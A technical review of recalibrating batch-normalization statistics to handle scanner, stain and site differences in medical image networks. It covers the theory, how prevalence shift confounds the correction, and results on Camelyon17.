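# Recalibrating batch-normalization statistics for scanner and site shift in medical imaging

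## Scanner differences, site differences and batch normalization

Neural networks that read medical images are trained on scans from a limited number of hospitals, and their accuracy often falls when other hospitals use them. Recalibrating batch normalization is a simple way to recover part of the lost accuracy. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using means and variances saved from the training images. Recalibration replaces these with means and variances computed on images from the new hospital. It changes no learned weights and needs only images, without diagnoses or outlines from a radiologist. Below, "source" means the hospitals that supplied the training data, and "target" means the hospital, scanner or protocol where the network is used.

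### What changes from one hospital to the next

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) intensities have no fixed physical unit, so the same brain tissue can look brighter or darker depending on the scanner's vendor, its magnetic field strength and the protocol (the scan settings). Computed tomography (CT) has a calibrated intensity scale, but the sharpness and noise of its images depend on the reconstruction kernel, a filter applied when the computer turns raw X-ray measurements into an image. In pathology, a laboratory stains tissue with dyes before a slide scanner digitizes it, and both the staining recipe and the scanner alter the colors. Patients also differ between sites in age, body weight, and how common and severe the disease is among them.

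Scanners leave traces in images that software can detect. Bento, Fantini and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning in Large and Multi-Site Structural Brain MR Imaging Datasets*, cite a model that identified properties such as vendor and field strength from brain scans with over 98% accuracy. They also warn that if a pooled dataset contains patients scanned on one vendor's machine and healthy volunteers scanned on another's, a network can learn to recognize the machine instead of the disease.

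*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tumor classifier on Camelyon17, a public collection of small tissue images from hospitals with different staining protocols. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, which uses batch normalization throughout. Its accuracy was 0.966 on data like its training data, but 0.787 and 0.673 at two hospitals held out of training. It also underpredicted tumor, with an average prediction of 0.339 on the target images, half of which contained tumor. The study is about statistical estimation and does not measure how much of the loss came from stain, scanner or patient differences.

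Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, tried to isolate the scanner's effect. They trained a network to find prostate cancer on 582 slides and scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random cancer slide above a random cancer-free one. The AUC was 0.98 in cross-validation, 0.92 on an outside set of 85 slides and 0.83 on another of 50. When they rescanned the outside slides with the scanner used for the training set, the AUC rose to 0.88 on the smaller set and slipped to 0.91 on the larger. The scanner may therefore explain about a third of the loss on the smaller set and none on the larger. Even that third could be chance, since the smaller set had only 50 slides and a reported uncertainty of about 0.06 either way. When they used an image-to-image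 network to redraw the slides in the color and texture of the training set, the AUC reached 0.98 and 0.97, so most of the loss came from how the slides looked.

### How batch normalization works

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel is a map of how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed inserting a step that standardizes every channel, mainly to make training faster. For an activation x (one value in one channel) the layer computes

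y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns along with its other weights. The scale and offset exist because forcing every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 could limit what the layer can represent. With suitable values of γ and β the layer can even restore the original activations. In a convolutional network the mean and variance pool every position in every image, so a batch of N images with maps of height H and width W contributes N × H × W values per channel.

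The layer behaves differently in training and in inference, meaning the use of the finished network on new images. During training, the network processes images in small groups (mini-batches) and computes μ and σ² from each group, so an image's output depends on the other images in its group. Ioffe and Szegedy considered this dependence useful for training, but at inference they wanted the output "to depend only on the input, deterministically", so they fixed the statistics. The fixed mean is the average of the mini-batch means. The fixed variance is the average of the mini-batch variances, multiplied by m/(m − 1) to correct for the batch size m. Software usually approximates both with moving averages, updating them slightly after each training batch.

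These saved means and variances, called the stored statistics, are part of the model file, so every hospital that installs the network gets the same values. Once they are fixed, the layer multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, both the same for every scan. Training fits γ and β using labels, as it does the other weights, but it measures μ and σ² from activations. This requires only images, so a hospital can measure μ and σ² again without annotating anything.

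### How a new scanner makes the stored statistics wrong

If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the training scans, the layer subtracts 2 and divides by 1, ignoring ε. With γ = 1 and β = 0, its output on source images then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose that a new scanner gives brighter images with more contrast, so that every activation x in this channel becomes 1.5x + 0.5. The channel's mean is now 3.5 and its standard deviation 1.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so its output has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. In most networks the next operation sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. If the values follow a bell curve, half of them were positive with the old scanner and about 84% are positive with the new one. A channel that used to respond to a particular texture is now active across most of the image.

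The next layer then combines this channel with dozens of others, each shifted by its own amount, using weights trained on standardized inputs. Its activations move away from their stored mean and variance, and the error passes to the layer after it.

With target statistics, the channel's mean and variance on unlabeled images from the new scanner, the layer subtracts 3.5 and divides by 1.5. Since (1.5x + 0.5 − 3.5) / 1.5 = x − 2, the output is exactly what the old scanner would have given. The same cancellation works for any positive scaling and any offset, which can differ between channels. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) make the general point that new statistics remove such a change exactly in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*.

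A convolution is a weighted sum, so if a scanner multiplies every pixel by one number and adds another, each channel in the first layer is also scaled and shifted, and correcting the first layer corrects everything after it. Standardizing each image's brightness before it enters the network would also remove this difference. Recalibration is more useful when the change differs from channel to channel, as when a protocol brightens one tissue and darkens another. Blur, noise and lost resolution match a per-channel scale and shift less closely, because they change the content of the image as well as its scale.

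### Recalibration and its origin

Recalibration replaces the stored statistics in the batch normalization layers with target statistics and leaves every learned weight, including γ and β, unchanged. Each layer's target statistics must come from activations that the earlier layers produced after their own correction. A single pass of the images through the network can do this by correcting each layer in turn. Researchers call the procedure adaptive, prediction-time or test-time batch normalization, depending on the paper and on which images supply the statistics.

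The idea goes back to Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), who named their method AdaBN in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. In a pilot experiment, they used two photograph collections that covered the same categories, one of them gathered through a search engine. They concatenated one layer's means and variances for each mini-batch of 64 images, and a linear classifier identified almost perfectly which collection each batch came from. This held in both shallow and deep layers, so they concluded that adjusting only the output layer would not be enough. They hypothesized that a network's weights store information about labels, while its batch-normalization statistics store what is specific to a collection of images.

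AdaBN's first results were modest. On a benchmark of office objects photographed in three settings, it raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.9 points on three of the six transfers between settings and fell by up to half a point on the other three.

Research on corrupted photographs brought wider interest in 2020. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reported results on ImageNet-C, a test set that applies blur, noise, weather effects and digital artifacts to 50,000 ordinary photographs. Its score, the mean corruption error, expresses a network's errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. Recalculating the batch-normalization statistics cut the error of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 76.7% to 62.2%. It helped all the families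 of architecture among the 25 networks tested, typically by about 10 points, but did not help a group of networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The largest of these got slightly worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached an error of 60.28% on the same benchmark and found that the method also brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Their results were weaker on more natural kinds of shift and mixed for pre-trained networks.

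Both 2020 papers tested recalibration under favorable conditions, because each corruption affected every image in the same way and the mix of object categories did not change. Schneider and colleagues offered medical imaging as a parallel, since a different X-ray system or slide scanner alters every image it produces. The parallel holds for the equipment, but the patients also change when the hospital does.

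### Three forms and what each needs

**Site calibration** applies AdaBN to a hospital. Someone collects a pool of unlabeled scans, computes the target statistics once and freezes them. The network is then as deterministic as before, so a scan's result does not depend on other scans or have to wait for them. The system keeps a mean and a variance for each channel, but no patient images. The hospital has to gather a pool at the start, and again whenever a new scanner or protocol makes the statistics out of date. A hospital with several scanners also has to decide whether to keep separate statistics for each. Li and colleagues recommended standardizing every image with the statistics of its own domain, which would mean one set per scanner if the scanners differ much.

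The best-known figures on pool size come from photographs. Schneider and colleagues found that, without the stored statistics, a ResNet-50 needed about 8 images to do better than the unadapted network, and that the gains leveled off after roughly 16 to 32. Those images were independent of one another, whereas 32 slices from one CT scan all show the same patient, so for medical use the number of patients is probably a better measure of pool size.

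**Batch-adapted inference** recomputes the statistics on each batch of scans as the network processes it, and carries none of them over to the next batch. Nado and colleagues designed it for data centers where thousands of examples may arrive every second and waiting for a batch takes milliseconds. In their image experiments they used batches of 100 and 500. A radiology department receives scans far more slowly, so the first patient's result would have to wait for the other patients' scans. The same scan can also give a different output depending on which other scans are in its batch, a dependence that Ioffe and Szegedy had deliberately removed.

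Some methods lie between these two and update a moving average of the statistics as images arrive. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes using test-time statistics as a common strategy, and lists current systems that recompute them for each batch and others that average them over time. A moving average shortens the wait, but it makes the statistics depend on earlier patients. *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (2026), a study of heart MRI from several centers, notes that the output of methods that alter a model's state can depend on scan order and earlier errors. According to *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), evaluations in medical segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) differ on whether statistics may accumulate from one sample to the next.

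**Per-volume statistics** come from a single 3D scan, and per-patient statistics come from all of one patient's scans. Neither uses other patients' data, and the system keeps nothing afterwards. This approach is more plausible for 3D scans than for photographs, because a block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels supplies about 2.1 million values per channel at full resolution, but after five halvings of resolution only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 remain. Because the values in every layer come from one patient, the statistics reflect that patient's anatomy and disease as well as the scanner.

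| Form | Images that supply the statistics | Does a result have to wait? | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site calibration | A pool of unlabeled scans from the target | Only until the pool is complete | One frozen mean and variance per channel |
| Batch-adapted inference | The scans in the current batch | Yes, until the batch is full | Nothing |
| Per-volume or per-patient statistics | One 3D scan, or one patient's scans | Not for other patients | Nothing |

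Any of the three can blend target statistics with stored ones instead of discarding the latter. Schneider and colleagues proposed the weighting

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_source + n/(N + n) · μ_target

and the same for the variance, where n is the number of target images and N is a chosen number that sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With N = 0 the network uses target statistics alone, and as N grows it returns to the stored ones. For fewer than 32 images they suggest an N between 8 and 128. If N is 16 and there is a single target image, that image gets a weight of 1/17, about 6%. So small a correction was enough to improve on the unadapted network in their tests, and one image brought the error down from 76.7% to 71.4%. The blend trades some of the correction for protection against a bad estimate, and someone has to choose N without labels from the target.

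### Networks that store no statistics

Recalibration applies only to networks that have stored statistics to replace. Three common alternatives to batch normalization use the same kind of formula but take the mean and variance from one image at a time, in training and in use alike:

- Instance normalization standardizes each channel of each image separately, over its spatial positions.
- Group normalization pools several channels of one image.
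- Layer normalization pools all the channels. In transformers, which cut an image into patches, it does so for each patch separately.

Instance normalization on a 3D scan is close to using per-volume statistics, but a network trained with instance normalization learns its weights under single-image statistics, whereas per-volume recalibration applies such statistics to weights learned under batch statistics. Ioffe and Szegedy objected to single-example normalization in general because it discards the absolute scale of the activations. That scale can matter in a medical image, for instance when a whole organ is abnormally bright.

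On corrupted photographs, Schneider and colleagues measured an error of 76.7% for a batch-normalized ResNet-50 with stored statistics, 72.4% for a ResNet-50 with group normalization, and 62.2% for the batch-normalized version after adaptation. The ordering was the same for the two larger networks they compared.

Current medical imaging networks use different kinds of normalization. The widely used segmentation framework nnU-Net uses instance normalization by default, as do many tools built on it. Recent pathology foundation models, such as UNI and Virchow, are vision transformers and use layer normalization, as does the image encoder of the segmentation model MedSAM. Batch normalization remains standard in convolutional classifiers of the ResNet and DenseNet families, including the Camelyon17 classifier described above, and some segmentation networks also use it. Recalibration therefore matters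 most for classification and for segmentation networks outside the nnU-Net family.

### Acquisition shift and prevalence shift

Acquisition shift is a change in images caused by the scanner, protocol, staining or reconstruction while the disease stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes it as a change in the function f in x = f(z), where x is the image and z is the unobserved underlying state of the body. Prevalence shift is a change in the share of cases that have the disease, while diseased images look the same as before. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) calls this label shift and gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, then deployed in a screening region with high prevalence. In segmentation, the related quantity is lesion burden, the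 share of an image or volume that diseased tissue occupies, which can vary between two patients on the same scanner.

Scanner and site differences often occur together. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a hypothetical brain tumor model trained on 3-tesla research scans, mostly of older patients, and then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. Image quality changes, which is acquisition shift. The age distribution also changes, and with it brain size and the frequency of different tumors; the paper calls this population shift.

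Machine learning papers often use a broader term, covariate shift, for any change in the images that leaves the relation between image and label intact. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for example, lists scanners, protocols and patient populations together as its causes. That grouping is too coarse for judging recalibration, because a different mix of patients also changes the means and variances that recalibration replaces. The usual remedies for prevalence shift do not change these statistics. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points to adjusting predicted probabilities, choosing the decision threshold and how evaluators measure performance. Confusingly, adjusting predicted probabilities is also called recalibration.

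Vianna and colleagues describe two hospitals whose liver ultrasound data differ in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence. The training set held 7,529 images from seven devices, and 84% of the images showed fatty liver. The target set held 550 images from a single machine that was absent from the training data. Its 55 patients all had obesity, which affects how ultrasound travels through the body, and 69% of the images showed fatty liver. Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics on those 550 images would give one new mean and one new variance per channel, both reflecting the combined effects of the machine, the patients' bodies and the prevalence of fatty liver.

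## What new statistics can and cannot correct in theory

One mean and one variance per channel are enough to undo a change in brightness and contrast. But these statistics also change when the patient mix changes, and recalibration then makes an unnecessary correction. A few lines of algebra show both effects, and a small example compares their sizes.

### Why a gain and an offset cancel

Suppose a new scanner turns every activation x in a channel into ax + b, where the gain a is positive and both numbers are the same for every image and every position. If the channel had mean μ and standard deviation σ at the source, its mean at the target is aμ + b. Every value now lies a times as far from the mean as before, so the standard deviation is aσ. With target statistics the layer computes

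(ax + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

which is what it computed for the same tissue at the source. The learned scale and offset then act on the same number as before, the next layer receives the input it received in training, and the network's output does not change. The constant ε spoils the equality slightly, but this matters only in channels that hardly vary.

Each condition in the proof excludes something that happens in hospitals. If the gain is negative, the normalized signal has its sign reversed. Switching from T1-weighted to T2-weighted MRI comes close to a negative gain because it turns fluid from dark to bright. If a hospital pools scans from two machines with different gains, no single mean and variance suits both. Schneider and colleagues tested the equivalent on photographs by mixing different corruptions together, and recalibration barely changed the error, which was 60.9%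 with it and 61.1% without it. A slide scanner that brightens red more than blue changes the relative contribution of each color to a first-layer filter's output, so the new channel is generally not a rescaled copy of the old one.

Small departures from the ideal form do limited damage. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, considered an activation that becomes ax + b + e, where the leftover e averages zero, is uncorrelated with x and is never larger than r. After recalibration, the value differs from the source value by at most

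2|x|δ + (r/a)(1 + 2δ), with δ = r/(aσ) < 1

where x is measured from the channel's mean. With a and σ equal to 1 and a leftover of at most 0.1, a value one standard deviation from the mean comes back to within 0.32 of where it was. The bound covers a single normalization step, so it does not limit how errors grow through dozens of layers.

### Scanner effects of another form

*RadEdit*, a 2023 paper on stress-testing medical image models, lists image resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the things that acquisition shift changes. Of these, only a change in contrast resembles a gain, and only if it is linear.

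Lower resolution weakens fine detail more than coarse structure. A filter that responds to edges loses most of its response to a thin fissure but less of its response to the border of a large organ. Recalibration divides by the new, smaller standard deviation, which raises both responses by the same factor, so it cannot correct the ratio between them or restore detail that the scanner never recorded.

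If noise adds variance τ² to a channel with variance σ², recalibration scales signal and noise together to bring the total, σ² + τ², back to 1. The noise's share of the variance doesn't change, so if signal and noise are equally strong, half of the variance is still noise after recalibration. A different reconstruction kernel also changes the texture of the noise, and filters that learned to use fine texture may respond to the new noise as if it were tissue.

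Contrast can change nonlinearly, brightening dark tissue a lot and bright tissue very little. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna et al., 2025) proves that matching the mean and variance can exactly invert a distortion only if the distortion is a gain plus an offset. The paper's method instead saves the percentiles of each channel's source activations and maps the percentiles of the target activations onto them. In theory this inverts any distortion that keeps values in the same order. The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer and exact knowledge of both distributions.

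Their measurements on ImageNet-C, the corrupted photographs described earlier, mostly fit the theory. At medium severity, recalibration raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 46.0% to 64.1% under contrast changes but lowered it from 38.0% to 37.2% under defocus blur. Noise was an intermediate case, with accuracy rising from 27.6% to 45.5%, still far below the roughly 76% that such a network reaches on clean photographs. Matching percentiles gave slightly higher average accuracy than recalibration over all 19 corruptions (54.4% against 53.1%) but lower accuracy under defocus blur (35.1%).

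Artifacts usually affect only part of an image. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the edges of small photographs, leaving only the central quarter of the area, and then recalibrated. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 52.5% on one dataset and from 22.6% to 11.8% on another. The black pixels had lowered the channel means, and recalibration raised every activation to compensate, including those in the untouched center. Medical images have similar regions, such as the padding around a scan or the dark corners outside an ultrasound beam, and the share of the image these regions fill changes when a site crops its images differently.

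In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) called the favorable cases measurement shifts, meaning shifts where restoring the features the network extracted at the source is enough to recover its accuracy. Their examples include changes of scanner and tissue stain. They found that the distributions of individual features were heavily skewed and often bimodal, so a mean and a variance describe them poorly. They therefore stored a histogram of each feature at the source and retrained the weights of the feature-extracting layers, starting with the earliest, until the target histograms matched. This can correct blur that recalibration cannot, but it changes learned weights. Like recalibration, it corrects any difference between the two sites' histograms as if the scanner had caused it.

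### How disease enters the mean and the variance

Suppose that a share p of the cases have the disease. In one channel, diseased cases average m1 and healthy cases average m0, and each group varies around its own average with variance s². The mean over all cases is

mean = p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0

The variance has two parts. One is s², the spread within each group. The other comes from the distance between the groups: diseased cases lie (1 − p)(m1 − m0) above the overall mean and healthy cases lie p(m1 − m0) below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by p and 1 − p gives p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)², so

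variance = s² + p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)²

Prevalence appears in both formulas, but it doesn't affect a channel that doesn't respond to the disease, because there m1 = m0. The more useful a channel is for diagnosis, the larger m1 − m0 is, and the more its statistics change with prevalence.

The following example adapts one from Burns and Steinhardt by moving the values up two units and adding a scanner change. The channel averages 0 in healthy cases and 4 in diseased cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half of the source cases are diseased, so the overall mean is 2, and the network calls a case diseased if its value is above that mean. A healthy case is flagged if it lies more than two standard deviations above its group's average, which happens 2.3% of the time.

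A new scanner applies a gain of 1.5 and an offset of 1, so healthy cases now average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The stored cut-off of 2 flags 25% of them. Recalibration at a site where half the cases are diseased moves the cut-off to the new mean of 4, and the false-positive rate returns to 2.3%.

If only 10% of cases at the new site are diseased, the mean is 1.6, which corresponds to 0.4 on the source scale (before the scanner's gain and offset). A cut-off there flags 34% of healthy cases, and recalibration does worse in this example than leaving the network unchanged.

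| Scanner, statistics and prevalence | Cut-off on the source scale | Healthy cases flagged | Diseased cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source scanner, stored | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| New scanner, stored | 0.67 | 25% | 0.04% |
| New scanner, recalibrated at 50% | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| New scanner, recalibrated at 10% | 0.4 | 34% | 0.02% |
| New scanner, recalibrated at 90% | 3.6 | 0.02% | 34% |
| New scanner, recalibrated on healthy cases only | 0 | 50% | none to miss |

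On the source scale, the recalibrated cut-off is 4p and the stored one is 0.67. In this example, recalibration therefore gives fewer false positives than no adaptation only if prevalence is above one in six. Different gains or offsets would change that threshold. Even with no scanner change, recalibrating at 10% prevalence would raise false positives from 2.3% to 34%, because the recalibrated cut-off would still be 4p on the source scale.

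The cut-off also moves in the wrong direction. When disease is rarer, a given value is less likely to indicate disease, so a rule that minimizes total errors should use a higher cut-off. With these two bell curves, the best cut-off at 10% prevalence is about 2.55, but recalibration sets it at 0.4. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that decision rules tuned at one prevalence may not hold at another, and recalibration makes that problem worse. Matching percentiles would do more harm in this example, because it forces half of all target cases above the source median of 2 and so flags about 44% of healthy cases.

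The same algebra applies to lesion burden, with voxels in place of patients. Suppose a network labels each voxel, with the same values of 0 and 4 for healthy and lesion voxels, and was trained on volumes in which lesions filled 10% of the space. Its cut-off is 2 on the source scale, and it now uses per-volume statistics on scans from the same scanner. In a scan where lesions fill 30% of the volume, the mean and standard deviation both rise, which raises the effective cut-off to 3.3, and the network misses about a quarter of the lesion voxels instead of 2.3%. In a scan where lesions fill 2%, the effective cut-off drops to 1.25, and the network labels about 10% of healthy voxels as lesion.

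Real networks have hundreds of channels, and one channel's errors can partly cancel another's, but experiments in which prevalence changed still found large losses of accuracy. Vianna and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of which patients are misclassified more often. In the last layers of a well-trained classifier, the classes form tight, separate clusters. If most of a batch belongs to one class, the batch mean lies close to that class's cluster, and subtracting it moves the cluster toward the decision boundary. The other clusters lie in roughly perpendicular directions and hardly move toward their own boundaries. The class that dominates the batch therefore loses the most accuracy, as the healthy cases do in the table.

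### Why patients count for more than voxels

The calculations so far assume enough images to measure the target mean exactly. With n patients and k voxels from each, the error in the estimated mean has variance

between-patient variance / n + within-patient variance / (n·k)

if voxels vary independently within a patient. More voxels shrink only the second term. Neighboring voxels resemble one another, so they shrink it more slowly than the formula implies.

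Suppose the disease raises the channel by 4 throughout a patient's scan. At 10% prevalence, the between-patient variance from disease alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44. In a batch of 8 patients, the estimated mean then has a standard error of 0.42, when the true mean is 0.4. Eight scans of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels supply about 17 million values per channel, but they barely reduce this error because it depends on how many of the eight patients are ill.

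At 10% prevalence, a batch of 8 has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no diseased case, which puts the cut-off near 0 and flags about half of the healthy patients. Another 38% of batches contain exactly one diseased case, which puts the cut-off near 0.5 and flags about 31% of the healthy patients. To have a 95% chance of including at least one diseased case, a pool needs 29 patients at 10% prevalence and 299 at 1%, which is more typical of screening.

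Blending target and stored statistics reduces sampling error. Kimura (2025), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, derived the weight on the stored mean that brings the blend closest to the true target mean. If the training set is large and the activations are not too skewed, it is approximately

(v/m) / (Δ² + v/m)

where v is the variance among target images, m is their number and Δ is the gap between the stored mean and the true target mean. In the worked example at 50% prevalence, the best weight on the stored mean is 26% for a batch of 8 and 8% for a batch of 32. The derivation treats the m samples as independent, so for medical scans m is closer to the number of patients than to the number of voxels or slices.

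Kimura's criterion measures distance from the target mean, regardless of what shifted that mean. At 10% prevalence, restoring the original cut-off would take a value of 4, but the target mean is 1.6 and the stored mean is 2. Every blend of these two means lies between 1.6 and 2, so no weight gives a value near 4, and the network flags between 25% and 34% of healthy cases. Kimura also proved that, under the stated assumptions, the adapted network's expected error is at most the unadapted network's error plus a penalty. This limits the harm from adaptation but does not establish a benefit.

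### The identifiability limit

No calculation can separate the effects of the scanner and the patients from unlabeled means and variances alone. In the worked example, two sites both give the network a channel with mean 0.4 and variance 2.44.

- The first has the source's scanner and 10% prevalence. The stored statistics work, and recalibration would raise false positives from 2.3% to 34%.
- The second has 50% prevalence and a scanner with a gain of about 0.70 and an offset of about −1.0. The stored statistics miss 61% of diseased cases, and recalibration would cut that to 2.3%.

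The numbers that recalibration uses are identical and the right decisions are opposite.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data, in unlimited supply, determine it. Unlabeled images reveal only the overall distribution of x, and

P(x) = p · P(x | diseased) + (1 − p) · P(x | healthy)

Prevalence shift changes p, the proportion of diseased cases, while a new scanner changes the feature distributions of the diseased and healthy classes. Many combinations of the two changes produce the same overall feature distribution. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the related result that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy at the target from unlabeled data without assumptions about the kind of shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) starts from the fact that an arbitrary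 joint change in features and labels is not identifiable.

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that restore identifiability. The simplest are that only prevalence changed or that only the images did, but a new hospital often changes both. *Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) addresses the case where both change. One of its conditions, as restated in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023), is that a scaling and an offset turn each class's feature distribution at one site into the same class's distribution at the other. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues) uses conditions of this kind to recover the changes in both class proportions and features.

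These methods use the whole shape of the distribution. One of the two sites above has a single hump with a small bump to its right and the other has two equal humps, so a method that assumes two bell curves could distinguish the sites. Shape helps less when the groups overlap heavily or the disease is rare.

*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves identifiability under different conditions, including that every class occurs in the target data. A run of scans with no diseased patients does not meet that condition.

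Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in image characteristics can alter a network's outputs much as a change in prevalence does. Their procedure estimates the new site's prevalence from the network's outputs, resamples the reference images to match it, and compares the two sets using features from a second network trained without diagnostic labels. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If some remains, they conclude that the images have changed, and they compare the first network's outputs to decide whether prevalence changed too. The prevalence estimate is the weak point, because the method for it comes from research on sites where only prevalence had changed.

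Information from outside the images can also help separate the scanner's effect from a difference in patients. If the hospital in the worked example knows from its records that 10% of its cases are diseased, then a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 5.49 imply a scanner gain of 1.5 and an offset of 1. This calculation needs each channel's healthy and diseased averages at the source, which the developer can compute from labeled training data. It also assumes that the scanner's effect is a gain and an offset. Scanning the same volunteers on both machines would show the scanner's effect without any difference in patients.

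### Burns and Steinhardt's objection and the replies

Burns and Steinhardt concluded from calculations like these that recalibration works when a shift moves all images and all positions in the same way, because it inverts a gain and an offset. It can do damage when they move differently. They thought it may be hard in practice to tell which case applies, so they doubted the value of recalibration in high-stakes uses and extended that doubt to unsupervised adaptation in general.

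They demonstrated three ways recalibration can fail, all on photographs. The first was the black border, and the second was a change in the mix of labels. On corrupted photographs in ten categories, recalibrating on images of a single category brought accuracy below 50%. The third occurred without any harmful shift, when recalibrating on ordinary, uncorrupted test images lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8% on one dataset and from 63.8% to 60.3% on another. They traced this to random cropping during training, which had put black padding into some images and added a spike to the activations. The test images had no padding, so recalibration shifted the remaining activations to make up for the missing spike. Accuracy returned to 94.8% and 64.0% when they computed the new statistics on images cropped as in training. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, though, cropping this way reduced the gain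 from recalibration, so it is not a general rule.

The new statistics helped mainly with one kind of shift. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-C and from 7.1% to 10.2% on photographs redrawn in other textures. But it fell from 63.2% to 60.9% on a newly collected version of ImageNet, whose photographs differed in subtler ways. Burns and Steinhardt compared the effect to style transfer, in which software redraws one picture in the style of another.

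This narrowness is partly an advantage for scanners, although the objection about labels still applies. A new stain or protocol is largely a change of style, which is the kind of change Eastwood and colleagues meant by measurement shift.

Several methods are meant to limit the correction to the parts of the network that respond to the scanner. Burns and Steinhardt themselves suggested the first. When they kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of 37 batch normalization layers, accuracy stayed high even with only one category present, which fits the idea that early layers detect edges and colors while late ones detect categories. Vianna and colleagues chose individual channels instead. They used labeled training data to measure how far each channel's statistics move when only one class is present, and they recalibrate the channels that move least, with fewer in deeper layers. They estimate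 the target's label mix from the network's own predictions.

Both approaches assume that the scanner and the disease affect different parts of the network, which is only roughly true. Schneider and colleagues found that image corruption shifted the statistics most in both early and late layers, so leaving the late layers' statistics unchanged gives up part of the correction. When a diagnosis depends on brightness or fine texture, the early layers that these methods recalibrate may also carry some of the disease signal.

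Another approach is to correct for the label mix before aligning anything. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on more than 500 pairs of source and target data and found widespread failures when label proportions changed. Resampling the target data to balance the predicted classes, then adjusting the final classifier to an estimate of the true proportions, often recovered 2 to 10 points of accuracy. When the proportions had not changed, these steps made less than half a point of difference.

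In the worked example, disease prevalence on the new scanner is 10%, and the unadapted network flags nearly all the diseased cases and 25% of the healthy ones. Resampling to equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases and recomputing the statistics puts the cut-off at 0.84 on the source scale, with 20% false positives. If this step is repeated with each new set of predictions, the cut-off settles near 1.65, with about 5% false positives, which recovers most of what recalibration lost. If the pool contains no diseased patients, the cut-off drifts to 0 and the network flags half of the healthy patients.

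## Classification tests at hospitals absent from training

In theory, recalibration works best when a new hospital stains or scans tissue differently but has the same mix of cases as the training hospitals. The best-known classification tests come close to these conditions because their test sets contain equal numbers of diseased and healthy images and each batch comes from a single hospital. The gains in these tests are large, but they shrink when researchers start from a better-trained network or use a different performance metric.

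### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 contains 1,000 digitized slides of lymph-node tissue, which pathologists examine for breast cancer that has spread. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, and only 50 slides, ten per hospital, have tumor outlines.

*WILDS* (2020), a group of benchmarks for models that face new conditions, cut those 50 slides into 455,954 patches of 96 × 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumor if its central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumor. The dataset includes nearly all the tumor patches and enough randomly chosen normal ones to balance the two classes in every hospital and split. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data, and the fifth the final test set of 85,054 patches. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabeled patches from the same five hospitals so that researchers could test adaptation, and kept average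 accuracy on the balanced test set as the score.

According to *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation* (2021), the benchmark's builders chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. This makes the benchmark a strong test of stain correction, but it probably overstates the usual benefit, because a hospital with a more ordinary stain would leave less to correct.

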